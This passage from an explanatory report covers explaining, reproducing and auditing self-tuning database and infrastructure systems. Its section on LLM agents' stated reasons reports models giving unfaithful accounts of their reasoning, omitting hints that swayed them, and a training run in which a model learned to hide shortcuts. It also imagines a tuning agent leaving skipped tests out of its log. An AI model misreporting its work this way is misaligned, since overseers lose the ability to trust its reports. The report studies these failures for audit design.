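Many engineers would say this is nothing new, because people never fully understood the systems they tuned by hand. Pavlo and colleagues argue that the correct configuration of a database depends on factors that people cannot reason about. Toohey calls radio chip design a "dark art" that took engineers years to learn. PostgreSQL kept its default cost for random disk reads long after servers had moved off the spinning disks that justified it.

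The bank's experience supports the objection. Its standard configurations changed only four to six of Oracle's 400-odd settings from their defaults, though administrators adjusted a few more for this application. When OtterTune ranked the settings by measured importance, only five of its top ten appeared in an administrator's top ten. The administrators had also made the main cache far smaller than in the best configurations.

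A person who changes six settings creates only 15 pairs of changes to think about, while a tuner that changes 40 creates 780. A colleague can also ask the person what a change was for, at least until that person leaves. People tend to make changes for a reason they can state, and even a wrong reason is useful because someone can check it.

Thompson argues that human designers can't consider every physical interaction at once, so they divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and then treat each part as a unit in a larger design. This makes the system easier to understand but may leave some of the hardware's capabilities unused. Artificial evolution doesn't need these divisions, so it can find solutions that ignore them.

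Database tuning falls between these extremes. People wrote the software in separate parts, and the manual describes what most of the settings are for, so a tuned database is much easier to investigate than Thompson's circuit. The objection is right that full understanding is an unrealistic standard, but tuning by software can still make a difference, because a tuner can add many undocumented dependencies in a few days, and operators who no longer tune by hand may lose the skill to notice them.

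### Copying a neural network into a decision tree

If a neural network chooses the settings, engineers can try to copy its behaviour into something easier to read, such as a decision tree, which is a series of questions that ends in an action. One path through a tree for the shop might say that if there are more than 500 requests per second and processor use is above 70 percent, the system should run 11 copies.

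Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a method called VIPER for making such copies. For the shop, it would work as follows:

1. The neural network runs a simulated service, and VIPER records each situation and the number of copies the network chooses.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree runs the simulated service. Because it makes some mistakes, it gets into situations that the network would have avoided.
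4. VIPER looks up what the network would have done in those situations and adds the answers to the examples.
5. It fits a new tree, giving priority to situations where a mistake would be costly, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the tree that performed best in tests.

The third and fourth steps matter because the network's own record contains few examples of recovering from trouble. A tree trained only on that record would have little to copy if it let the service become overloaded.

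To decide which situations deserve priority, VIPER uses the network's estimates of future reward:

weight = estimated reward of the best action − estimated reward of the worst action

Suppose that on a quiet night the best number of copies would earn a reward of 100 and the worst would earn 99. The choice hardly matters, so the weight, which is the difference between the two rewards, is just 1. During a sale, the best number might earn 100 and the worst 20, for a weight of 80. If the record contains 990 quiet situations and 10 from sales, the sales make up 1 percent of the record but, after weighting, about 45 percent (800 ÷ 1,790) of the examples used to fit the tree.

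The weighting shows why the percentage of decisions on which the tree and the network agree is a poor measure of what was lost in copying. If a tree differs from the network in 1 percent of situations, it could perform just as well when those situations all occur on quiet nights, but cause an outage when they all occur during sales. Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on simple control problems, including versions of the video game Pong, and found that the trees performed as well as the original networks. They could also prove properties of the trees mathematically, such as that one tree would never lose a simplified game.

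Computer networks are a harder test. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a tool called Metis that uses a similar method. One of the systems they copied was Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of each piece of an online video based on the state of the connection and how much video has already downloaded. The decision trees performed less than 2 percent worse than the neural networks they replaced.

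The work also showed that Pensieve almost never chose two of the six available quality levels, even when one of them suited the connection best. An operator who looked only at Pensieve's average score would probably have missed this flaw, because the score was good.

Metis uses another method for systems that make decisions about a whole network at once, such as choosing routes for data. It gradually hides connections between parts of the problem and looks for those it can't hide without changing the decision. This resembles Thompson's search for the cells that mattered. It gives an operator a short list of the links that determined a route.

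A balanced decision tree with 200 possible endings takes about eight questions to reach any one of them. An engineer can therefore follow a single decision in a minute, but understanding the whole policy means reading and comparing 200 rules. A smaller tree is easier to understand but is usually a less accurate copy.

If the team replaces the network with the tree, the tree describes exactly how the controller makes decisions. If the network still runs the system and the tree is only used to explain it, the two may disagree in situations the training never covered, which are likely to be the ones where engineers most need an explanation.

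The method suits only some tuners. Engineers could copy CDBTune's neural network because it is a policy, but VIPER compares a limited list of actions, so they would have to divide a continuous setting such as cache size into steps. SelfTune has no such policy. It moves a number up or down according to past rewards, so there is no further reason for a tree to recover. Even a perfect copy of CDBTune's network would show only which conditions lead to a 20-gigabyte cache, not why that cache makes the database faster.

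### Explanations in terms of the system

Some newer methods try to describe decisions in terms that engineers already use. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) translates the decisions of mobile network controllers into symbols for changes in familiar quantities, such as an increase in a group's share of radio capacity. It combines these symbols into rules about what the controller tends to do in different conditions. Engineers can also use the rules to replace some of the controller's actions. In one test, this improved the median total reward by 12 percent over the controller acting alone, which suggests that the rules captured some of the controller's real weaknesses.

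SysInsight, the tuner that analyzes MySQL's source code, comes closer to explaining why a setting works because its rules connect settings to bottlenecks. An engineer who reads its rule about the cache learns that the database was spending too much time looking for free space. The explanation is still incomplete, because in 13 percent of recorded cases the same change under the same conditions did not help.

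### A scheduling rule in readable code

Another approach is to search for a readable rule from the start, so there is no neural network to explain afterwards. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test scores each version. The researchers used this system to improve how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres.

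A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, or the reverse, and whatever is left over is then useless. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula that scores each machine with room for a new job. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the formula is:

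score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The formula chooses machine C and ranks B last. If the job went to B, B would have 2 cores and 56 gigabytes of memory left. One more job of the same kind would use up the cores and leave 48 gigabytes of memory with no cores to use it.

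An engineer can work out most of this from the formula. The last two terms add up to 2 when the job uses equal shares of processor and memory, and to more when the shares differ, so they penalise a poor match. The first two terms favour machines with more room. The formula only ranks machines that can hold the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit.

Google tested the rule in a simulator and then used it across its data centres, where it recovered on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict. This is good evidence that a readable rule need not be slower or less efficient, at least for a problem that a short formula can describe.

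The formula still doesn't show why all four terms should have the same weight, or whether doubling the last two would make the data centres less efficient. It also favours emptier machines, which is the opposite of a common packing method that puts each item in the tightest space that will hold it. The reason is probably the mix of jobs at Google, though an engineer would need the simulator to confirm that. But the engineer can see exactly what to test, which isn't true of a network with thousands of weights.

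### An LLM agent's stated reasons

An LLM agent can write down a reason for every change it makes, as TuxBot does. This seems to be the simplest solution to unexplained settings, provided the written reason is what actually led to the decision.

A language model can give a wrong account of how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal calculations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the digits and carrying the 1. The answer was correct and the method is valid, but the model had not used that method.

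Models can also leave out a reason that influenced them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

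Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning might have thought the penalty had worked.

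Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. Operators could make a similar mistake with a tuning agent. If a team lowers the agent's training score whenever it admits in the change log that it skipped a test, the agent might learn to run the test or just to leave out the admission. The log would look better either way, so the team would need a separate record of which tests ran.

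None of these experiments involved tuning a live system, and the results from 2025 come from older models, so an operator can't use the percentages to estimate how often a current agent's log would be wrong. The experiments do show that a sensible explanation and a good result are not enough to establish why a model acted as it did.

For many settings, an engineer can test the model's stated reason as a claim about the database, without knowing what happened inside the model. Suppose an agent raises the shop's cache from 12 to 20 gigabytes and writes that queries were waiting for the disk. If that is correct, the database should read from the disk less often after the change, and queries whose data already fitted in the cache should speed up least. If queries get faster but disk reads stay the same, the stated reason is probably wrong, though the new value may still be worth keeping.

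Such a test takes time and needs measurements that the agent did not write. With a new proposal every few seconds, as in TuxBot, nobody could check them all. A team could instead test the reason only when a value is about to become permanent, and record the result beside the value. A later engineer would then know whether the explanation had passed a test or was only what the agent wrote at the time.

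## Can a tuned configuration be reproduced?

Engineers may want to reproduce a tuned configuration even if they can't explain it. They might want to copy its settings to another machine, get the same performance there, or run the tuner again and arrive at the same settings. Suppose a tuner has made the shop's database 30 percent faster and the shop opens a second site. The team could copy every setting and still get a slower database. It could also run the tuner again at the new site and get different settings that work just as well.

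### Copying the settings

A list of values may be useless on a machine that runs different software. At Société Générale, one of the three most important settings selects which release's query-planning features Oracle uses, and its best value was 12.2.0.1. According to Van Aken and colleagues, the test copies ran Oracle 12.2 but the live database ran 12.1. The bank would probably have had to upgrade the live database before using the best configuration.

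Reproducible builds prevent this kind of mismatch. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same source files and tools always produces the same software. NixOS, a Linux distribution, applies this idea to an entire machine by building it from a description. The description can fix the versions of the database, its libraries and the tuner, as well as the contents of the database's configuration file, so two machines built from it start with the same query planner and cache size. The results aren't always identical to the last bit, because some tools write the date into the files they produce, but such differences rarely affect performance.

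A NixOS rebuild still loses any value that the tuner changed only in the running database. NixOS also can't hold constant the database's data, customers' queries, or the load from other companies' programs on the same physical computer. Any of these can make two machines with identical software perform differently.

### The same settings on different machines

*TUNA* measured how much cloud machines differ by running benchmarks on 43,641 virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud over 68 weeks, from May 2023 to September 2024. The researchers created most of the machines for a single round of tests and deleted them straight afterwards, so the results cover many physical computers.

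Processor and disk performance had a standard deviation of less than 1 percent of the average, much lower than earlier studies had found. Memory speed varied by about 5 percent, and the performance of processor caches and operating-system tasks varied by roughly 9 to 14 percent. A machine that the researchers kept running throughout the study changed too slowly to show the full range of variation, so testing one machine for longer does not replace testing several.

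The study also included cheaper "burstable" machines, which run at full speed only while they have credits. PostgreSQL lost more than half its speed when such a machine ran out of disk credits. A tuner could easily record the slowdown as an effect of the settings it was testing at the time.

The researchers then tuned PostgreSQL in 30 separate sessions, on 30 virtual machines with the same specification in the same region. Every session began with the same ten configurations and ran for 50 iterations. The researchers ran the best configuration from each session on ten new machines. Thirteen of these 30 configurations were unstable, meaning they ran well on some machines and badly on others. Of all the configurations the tuner tried, 39 percent were unstable.

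According to the paper's abstract, as many as 63.3 percent of the configurations chosen as best can lose 30 percent or more of their performance when deployed. Microsoft's summary of *TUNA* limits this to "some workloads". In the detailed PostgreSQL experiment, 13 of the 30 configurations chosen as best, or 43 percent, were unstable, so the 63.3 percent figure is better read as a worst case than as a typical rate.

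Such losses came from the way PostgreSQL plans queries; differences in hardware speed were too small to cause them directly. Before running a query, PostgreSQL estimates how long several plans would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate. For one query in the benchmark, two plans had almost the same estimate, but one took about a hundred times as long to run. Under an unstable configuration, a slight difference between machines was enough to change which plan PostgreSQL chose, and on the slow machines it occasionally chose the slower one.

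An engineer who compared a fast machine with a slow one would therefore find the same settings on both and no configuration drift. The researchers identified several settings that could contribute to the problem, all of which turn query-planning methods on or off. But the harmful combinations differed from one configuration to the next, so they could not write a simple rule to avoid them.

Even when the researchers tuned PostgreSQL on dedicated physical machines, eight of the ten configurations they found by testing on a single machine were unstable.

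### Tuning on ten machines

The researchers built TUNA to find settings that work on many machines. It leaves the choice of what to try next to an existing method, such as Bayesian optimisation, and changes how the trials are measured and scored:

1. TUNA tries a new configuration on one machine. If the configuration does well, TUNA tries it on more machines, up to ten.
2. It subtracts the lowest result from the highest and divides by the average. If the answer is more than 30 percent, TUNA treats the configuration as unstable and halves its score.
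3. If the configuration is stable, TUNA corrects each result for noise. It uses a model that has learned how readings such as processor and memory use relate to unusually fast or slow runs on each machine.
4. It gives the lowest corrected result to the optimiser.

In the paper's example, a configuration handles 500, 450 and 530 transactions per second on three machines. The gap of 80 between the highest and lowest results is 16.2 percent of the average, so the configuration is stable. The model corrects the results to 500, 460 and 520. The optimiser receives the lowest of these, 460, because an average could hide one very slow machine.

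The researchers calculated that ten machines were enough to give a 95 percent chance of catching every unstable configuration in a session. They compared TUNA with ordinary tuning on a single machine by running the winning configurations on ten new machines.

On the benchmark with the troublesome query, configurations from ordinary tuning were slightly faster, averaging 1,989 transactions per second against 1,925 for TUNA. But the standard deviation of their throughput was about three times as large (206 against 69), and two of them were slower on average than PostgreSQL's default settings. On a workload from Microsoft's business, TUNA's configurations took 33.2 seconds on average, compared with 62.5 for ordinary tuning and 79.4 for the defaults.

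In tests on Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, three of the configurations from ordinary tuning crashed the database in about 30 percent of runs. None of TUNA's configurations crashed it, but their response times were 4.3 percent longer.

These comparisons gave both methods eight hours, so TUNA had ten machines' worth of trials. When each method had 500 trials on the first benchmark, TUNA's configurations were 9.2 percent faster on average than those from ordinary tuning, and their standard deviation was 87.8 percent lower. The extra trials alone had helped ordinary tuning find faster configurations, but these were even less stable.

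Most of the stability came from the check for unstable configurations. Without it, average throughput rose from 2,572 to 2,810 transactions per second, but the standard deviation grew tenfold. The noise correction mainly helped TUNA reach the same performance about 13 percent sooner.

All of this applies to machines of the same type as those used for tuning. If the shop moves its database to machines with less memory, a configuration that was stable on ten of the old machines could still fail.

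### Why identical tuners reach different results

Noise also makes a tuning session hard to repeat. Suppose two cache sizes have true throughputs of 100 and 103 queries per second. The tuner measures each once, with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 percent of the true value.

The better setting's measured advantage averages 3, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5.15²), or about 7.2. It falls below zero about 34 percent of the time, and the tuner then picks the worse setting.

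If two identical tuners each make this comparison, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or about 45 percent. When they disagree, one then searches near the first cache size and the other near the second. Their later trials differ, and they may not converge again within the 50 or 150 iterations of a typical session. Giving both tuners the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, would not prevent this, because the seed doesn't affect how fast the machines run.

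Repeated measurements help, but slowly. With four measurements of each setting, the worse setting still has the higher average about 20 percent of the time, and reducing that to 5 percent takes 16 of each. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the shared storage is slow all afternoon, 16 measurements in a row can all be wrong in the same direction.

The TUNA paper also tested how noise affects a whole tuning session by adding artificial errors to measurements from dedicated machines. With 5 percent noise, the tuner needed 100 iterations to reach the performance it reached in 40 without noise. With 10 percent, it took more than four times as long as without noise.

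At Société Générale, one machine's results varied up to fourfold. The ranking of the five test machines also changed over time, so Van Aken and colleagues could not reliably compare two tuning sessions on different machines, or even on one machine at different times.

Their repeated sessions show that identical tuners can produce very different results. In one experiment, OtterTune selected the 20 settings to tune. The best session with a Gaussian process improved performance by 27 percent over the bank's configuration, but the worst did not improve on it. The researchers partly blamed the poor results in this experiment on unusually noisy storage that month.

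### DarwinGame's tournaments

A slowdown distorts the comparison less if it affects both settings at once. If the machine loses 10 percent of its speed while the two cache sizes run side by side, their throughputs fall from 100 and 103 to 90 and 92.7, so the better size still has the higher throughput.

The tuner in *DarwinGame* (Basu Roy, Gadepally and Tiwari, 2025) uses this principle. It runs several copies of a program at once on the same machine, each with a different configuration, and ranks them by how much work they complete. Each of these runs is one game in a tournament.

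DarwinGame was tested on programs with between 3.8 and 7.8 million possible configurations. It divides these into 10,000 groups and plays games of up to 32 configurations within each group, increasingly matching the strongest against each other. The group winners advance to a stage that also rewards consistency and gives a configuration that loses once a second chance, in case it was unlucky. In the last rounds, only two configurations run at a time and the faster one wins.

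Basu Roy and colleagues repeated the whole tuning process 100 times on Amazon's cloud. DarwinGame picked the same configuration 93 times, while the next best tuner picked 42 different ones. This variation mattered because the configurations were not equally fast. DarwinGame's choices took 4.2 percent longer on average than the best configuration the researchers could find on dedicated machines, and the next best tuner's took more than 40 percent longer.

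DarwinGame and TUNA solve different problems. TUNA runs a configuration on many machines to check that it works on all of them. Its tests measured how well the winning configurations performed, not whether repeated tuning sessions chose the same one. DarwinGame compares configurations more fairly, which is why its choice is so repeatable.

In the side-by-side method, the copies compete for memory and processor caches, so the winner of a large game may be the configuration that performs best under crowding. When Basu Roy and colleagues ran as many as 1,000 promising configurations together, the winner was far slower than the best one. The two-player finals reduce this problem. The method also requires running many copies of the program on one machine, which would be impractical for a 1.1-terabyte database like the bank's.

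### What a rerun needs

DarwinGame can often reach the same answer again without repeating the same steps. An engineer who wants to know why a tuner made a particular choice has to repeat the steps as well, and that requires much more information:

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The data, the earlier settings and the contents of the cache all affect the first measurements |
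| Workload trace | Performance depends on which queries arrive, and when |
| Order of changes | Each result influences what the tuner tries next |
| Tuner version | A new release may choose differently from the same results |
| Training data | Results from earlier sessions change the tuner's predictions |
| Random seed | Many tuners make some of their choices at random |
| Hardware | Memory, processors, storage and other users of the machine affect every measurement |

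Van Aken and colleagues controlled much of this. They replayed the bank's queries with their original timing and gave each copy of the database its own tuning manager, so one session could not learn from another. They also measured disk speed before each trial. The tuner did not use this measurement, but it helped the researchers explain strange results.

At first, the researchers still missed a daily maintenance task that slowed Oracle down at the same time every evening. Finding it took longer than they would have liked because they had not been collecting measurements from the operating system. They then turned the task off. A record of the starting state should therefore include any scheduled jobs.

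Even with everything in the table, a second session on a shared cloud would produce new measurements with new errors. To make the tuner repeat its decisions exactly, engineers would have to give it the recorded measurements. This replay would show whether the log accurately records the tuner's choices, but not whether the settings it chose are good.

### What production systems keep

Ordinary production tools keep only part of this information. Microsoft's SQL Server can detect that a query has become slower after a change of plan and force the database to return to the earlier plan. This directly remedies the kind of instability that TUNA found in PostgreSQL. According to Microsoft's *sys.dm_db_tuning_recommendations (Transact-SQL)*, the record of each decision includes the reason for it, when it took effect, whether a person or the system applied it, and the average processor time under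 both plans.

An engineer could use this record to learn why the database changed a plan, but not to replay the decision, because it contains averages rather than the sequence of queries behind them. SQL Server discards the record whenever the database engine restarts, so Microsoft advises administrators who want to keep it to copy it regularly.

Google Cloud offers a log for the Kubernetes controller that adjusts the processor and memory allowance of each copy of an application. According to *Collect vertical Pod autoscaler event logs*, operators have to switch the log on, and it needs a recent version of the cluster software. The controller then logs a new recommendation every minute, with the values before and after it applies any limits. The log also gives a confidence rating, which is "high" whenever the controller has processed ten or more readings.

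The timestamps in this log make it easy to recover the order of changes. But its documented fields do not include the usage readings, the version of the algorithm or a random seed. Without the readings, nobody can repeat the controller's calculation. The missing seed may not matter, since a controller that calculates its answer directly from past usage does not need random choices.

The controller needs past readings for only a short time to do its own work. *Vertical Pod Autoscaler*, an early design by kgrygiel and mwielgus, proposed storing at least eight days of usage, enough to capture weekly peaks, and using the stored data only to restart the controller. Deckhouse, a Kubernetes platform, documents a checkpoint that saves the controller's internal state for the same purpose. The checkpoint does not show how the controller arrived at last month's value, so an operator who wanted to trace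 it would have to save the readings separately.

### Tuners that use a hosted language model

A tuner such as TuxBot, which gets its next proposal from a language model, may depend on a model that runs on another company's computers. The operator can't store a copy of such a model, and the company can change or withdraw it.

Some model names refer to whatever version is current. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 6 August lists an update to the model behind the name "chat-latest". A tuner that used this name could start making different proposals even though its own code and settings had not changed. Using a fixed version avoids this, but only while the provider offers it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company notified developers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, under both its general name and the dated name of the exact version. Requests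 to a retired model fail. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and hopes to make old models available again, but acknowledges that researchers lose access to them in the meantime.

Results can vary even while the model is available. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* explains that developers can set a seed to get "(mostly) deterministic" replies, provided everything else in the request is the same. OpenAI sometimes changes the systems that run its models, so it also returns a code, called a fingerprint, that helps developers notice such changes but doesn't let them restore the original system. In 2023, OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warned of a small chance that replies would differ even when the seed, the request and the fingerprint all matched. A different number in one reply could change the tuner's later choices, just as a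 noisy measurement can.

Operators can still save every request and reply, along with the model's exact name. These records would let them copy the settings and see what the model proposed at each step. After the provider retires the model, though, they could not test what it would have proposed if one measurement had been different. They could run that test on a model with downloadable weights, as long as they keep their own copy of the weights and the software that runs them.

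## What can an audit of a self-tuning system establish?

A configuration audit checks whether an authorized person approved the settings a system is running. An auditor can do this without rerunning the tuner or knowing why a setting works. But the audit depends on records of approval, and a tuner changes settings without anyone approving the changes.

### How a configuration audit works

An audit has four steps:

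1. The auditor obtains the baseline, which is the configuration the organisation approved on a certain date.
2. The auditor collects the record of every change approved since then.
3. A person or a program reads the live settings and compares them with the baseline and the approved changes.
4. The team that runs the system explains each remaining difference. If it can't, it investigates and then either approves the new value or reverses it.

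Suppose the online shop approved a baseline on 1 October and an auditor checks the system on 5 November:

| Setting | Baseline | Approved change | Live value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database cache | 12 GB | None | 20 GB | Unexplained difference |
| Connection limit | 200 | 300, on 10 October | 300 | Explained difference |
| Forced write to disk | Every commit | None | Every commit | No difference |
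| Copies of the checkout service | 4 | 6, on 20 October | 4 | Approved change missing |

The last row needs investigating even though the live value matches the baseline. Either nobody made the approved change or something later undid it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the widely used *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019). According to a summary by the Missouri Office of Administration, organisations should propose, review, test and approve each change before making it, and analyse its effect on security. They should then monitor the system for unauthorised changes, misconfigurations and undocumented components. The guide is mainly about security, so an organisation that follows it may pay little attention to settings that affect only speed.

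Amazon Web Services recommends a similar procedure for systems that run AI agents. Its *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* advises teams to keep the baseline in version-controlled files, take regular snapshots of each environment and raise an alert about any difference that no approved change explains. The baseline should include the agents' instructions and guardrail settings, which teams often treat as low-risk. For a tuner based on a language model, changing the instruction from "reduce response time" to "reduce cost" could alter hundreds of later settings without anyone editing them directly.

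The comparison covers only what the auditor's tools can read. In its guidance *CIP-010-4 Controls Guidance and Compliance Failure Points*, WECC, which oversees the reliability of the power grid in western North America, asks power companies how they check the accuracy of their automated tools and how they document anything the tools do not capture.

### Where a tuner breaks the procedure

The second step fails first because nobody approves a tuner's changes individually. If one changes the shop's cache size every five minutes, it makes 288 changes a day, and an auditor who finds a 20-gigabyte cache has no approval to match it with. The team can't justify the difference by saying that the tuner set the value, because the same would be true of a harmful value.

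If the tuner wrote every new value into the documented baseline, the running configuration would always match it, but the match would show only that the copying works.

The third step also becomes weaker, because a snapshot records one moment. Suppose the tuner turns off the forced write to disk for ten minutes every day. A check at a random time has a 10 in 1,440 chance of catching this, or about 0.7 percent. The auditor needs a log of every change to find such changes reliably.

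People can't read a log of that size, and a sample can easily miss a rare problem. If one change in 1,000 breaks a requirement, a random sample of 60 changes has about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.999^60) of including a bad one. The auditor would have to read about 3,000 changes to raise the chance to 95 percent.

A program can check every change in the log if it has rules to apply, such as "the forced write must always be on" or "the cache must stay between 8 and 24 gigabytes". An audit of a tuner that makes many changes therefore depends on people approving such rules in advance.

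### The rules for the North American power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory cybersecurity standards for the companies that run the power grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves these standards. The existing standard on configuration changes, CIP-010-4, uses a baseline with five elements: the operating system or firmware, installed software, custom software, network ports and security patches. Companies must authorise and document changes to these elements and update the baseline within 30 days. For the systems that matter most to the grid, they must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

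None of the five elements is a performance setting. A tuner that changes a database's cache every five minutes could make 10,080 changes between two of these checks, and the company could still pass the audit.

In March 2026, FERC approved a replacement, CIP-010-5, which no longer requires a baseline (*Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC's *Cyber Security — Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) justifies dropping the requirement on the grounds that keeping a baseline up to date after each change becomes "more problematic" as companies automate their systems. Software may now run on whichever machine has room for it, so a list of what is installed on a particular machine soon loses its value.

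Companies must authorise any change that alters how their technical security controls behave. In the drafters' examples, a user can change a password and antivirus software can receive its regular updates without authorisation, but changing the password policy or the way the software receives updates requires it. If a company applied the same principle to a tuner, it would authorise the objective and the permitted ranges but not each value the tuner set within them.

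NERC's standard, *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments*, allows something close to this. Its examples of acceptable evidence include records "authorizing systems to automate changes". A company can therefore authorise an automated system once, but it must still verify that the affected security controls work. For the most important systems, it must normally test changes before using them in production. The 35-day check still applies, and companies must keep their evidence for three years.

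Most performance settings fall outside the new standard too. An exception is how virtual machines share processors and memory, because machines with different security needs may have to stay separate. A controller that rearranges virtual machines to save capacity might therefore need authorisation.

The 35-day check applies "per system capability", so a company can use another safeguard if it can show that a system cannot do what the standard requires. FERC was concerned that companies could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone. It ordered NERC to set criteria for the exception, make companies report when they use it, and send FERC an annual summary.

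FERC's order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), and CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory in 2028. Companies can adopt it earlier, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, and the first of those dates fell in late November 2026. Until a company switches, it must follow the older standard and keep a baseline.

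### The EU AI Act and the guidance from CISA

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to their use, and classes one as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the organisation using it must keep those logs for at least six months. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system.

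The term "safety component" excludes many tuners. The Act's introductory text gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A tuner that only makes a database faster would probably not qualify, even at a power company.

When the Act passed in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, so operators should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

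The most specific official advice on AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published it on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the cooling plant of a data centre.

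CISA and its partners advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, with timestamps, and to define limits for safe behaviour. They also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of human users and ordinary machines. Without a separate identity, an auditor might not be able to tell whether an engineer or a tuner made a change.

The guidance acknowledges that a full audit trail of an AI system's decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulations require one. It recommends exploring tools that explain those decisions but calls it an open question whether they are good enough for operational technology. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

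### What an activity log proves

A cloud provider's activity log, also called an audit log, is good evidence of who changed what, and when, which is why Yang and colleagues could use such logs to repair configuration files. An auditor needs other evidence for several important questions:

| Auditor's question | Evidence in the activity log | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change? | The account that sent the request | Proof that only the tuner uses that account |
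| What did it change, and when? | The request and its time | A reading of the live setting, to confirm the result |
| Why did it make the change? | Usually none | The tuner's objective and measurements |
| Was the change allowed? | Only that the account had permission | The approved list of settings and ranges |
| Does the system still meet its design? | None | The documented requirements and tests of them |

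An auditor can easily mistake permission for approval. The shop's tuner may need an account that can change any database setting, even though the shop has approved changes only to the cache. If the tuner turns off the forced write to disk, the log will show a valid request from an account with the necessary permission.

The log may also omit the change. A provider's log covers requests to the provider, but a tuner can change a setting by sending a command directly to the database or the operating system. TuxBot, for example, changes settings inside Linux. To audit such a tuner, the shop would need logs from the database, the operating system or the tuner itself.

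An auditor can get the objective and the measurements from a tuner's log, but should be cautious about relying on it alone. A faulty tuner might record a change that never took effect, and an LLM agent's stated reason may not be its real one. Comparing the tuner's log with the database's log would reveal missing or false entries, as long as the tuner can't edit both.

Even perfect logs would not be enough to answer the last question in the table. They could prove that the cache was 20 gigabytes at noon, that the tuner set it, and that the shop had approved values up to 24. But someone has to know about the nightly reporting job and test it to find out whether it can still run with a cache of that size.

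### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed method for approving changes before anyone knows exactly what they will be. Makers of medical devices that use AI often want to retrain their software on new data, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the FDA.

A maker can avoid repeated applications by including a predetermined change control plan in an earlier one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which remain in the August 2025 edition of the FDA guidance:

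- The description of modifications lists the planned changes.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The device's intended use is fixed, and in general so are the medical conditions and patients it is for. Within those bounds, the maker might plan to retrain the software to improve accuracy, accept images from a new model of scanner, or adapt the device to a particular group of patients. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test.

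The plan must also state whether people or software will introduce the changes, and how often. The FDA will consider automatic changes and suggests setting boundaries for them. A plan can allow devices to change differently at different hospitals, but it should describe the local conditions that would justify this.

The maker sets the pass mark for each test in advance and should test the software on data it did not use for training, generally from different sites. If a new version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. Releasing a significant change that breaks the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize devices or go to court in response. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

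Another rule prevents gradual drift. Makers of many devices get authorisation by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. They can use a changed version only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

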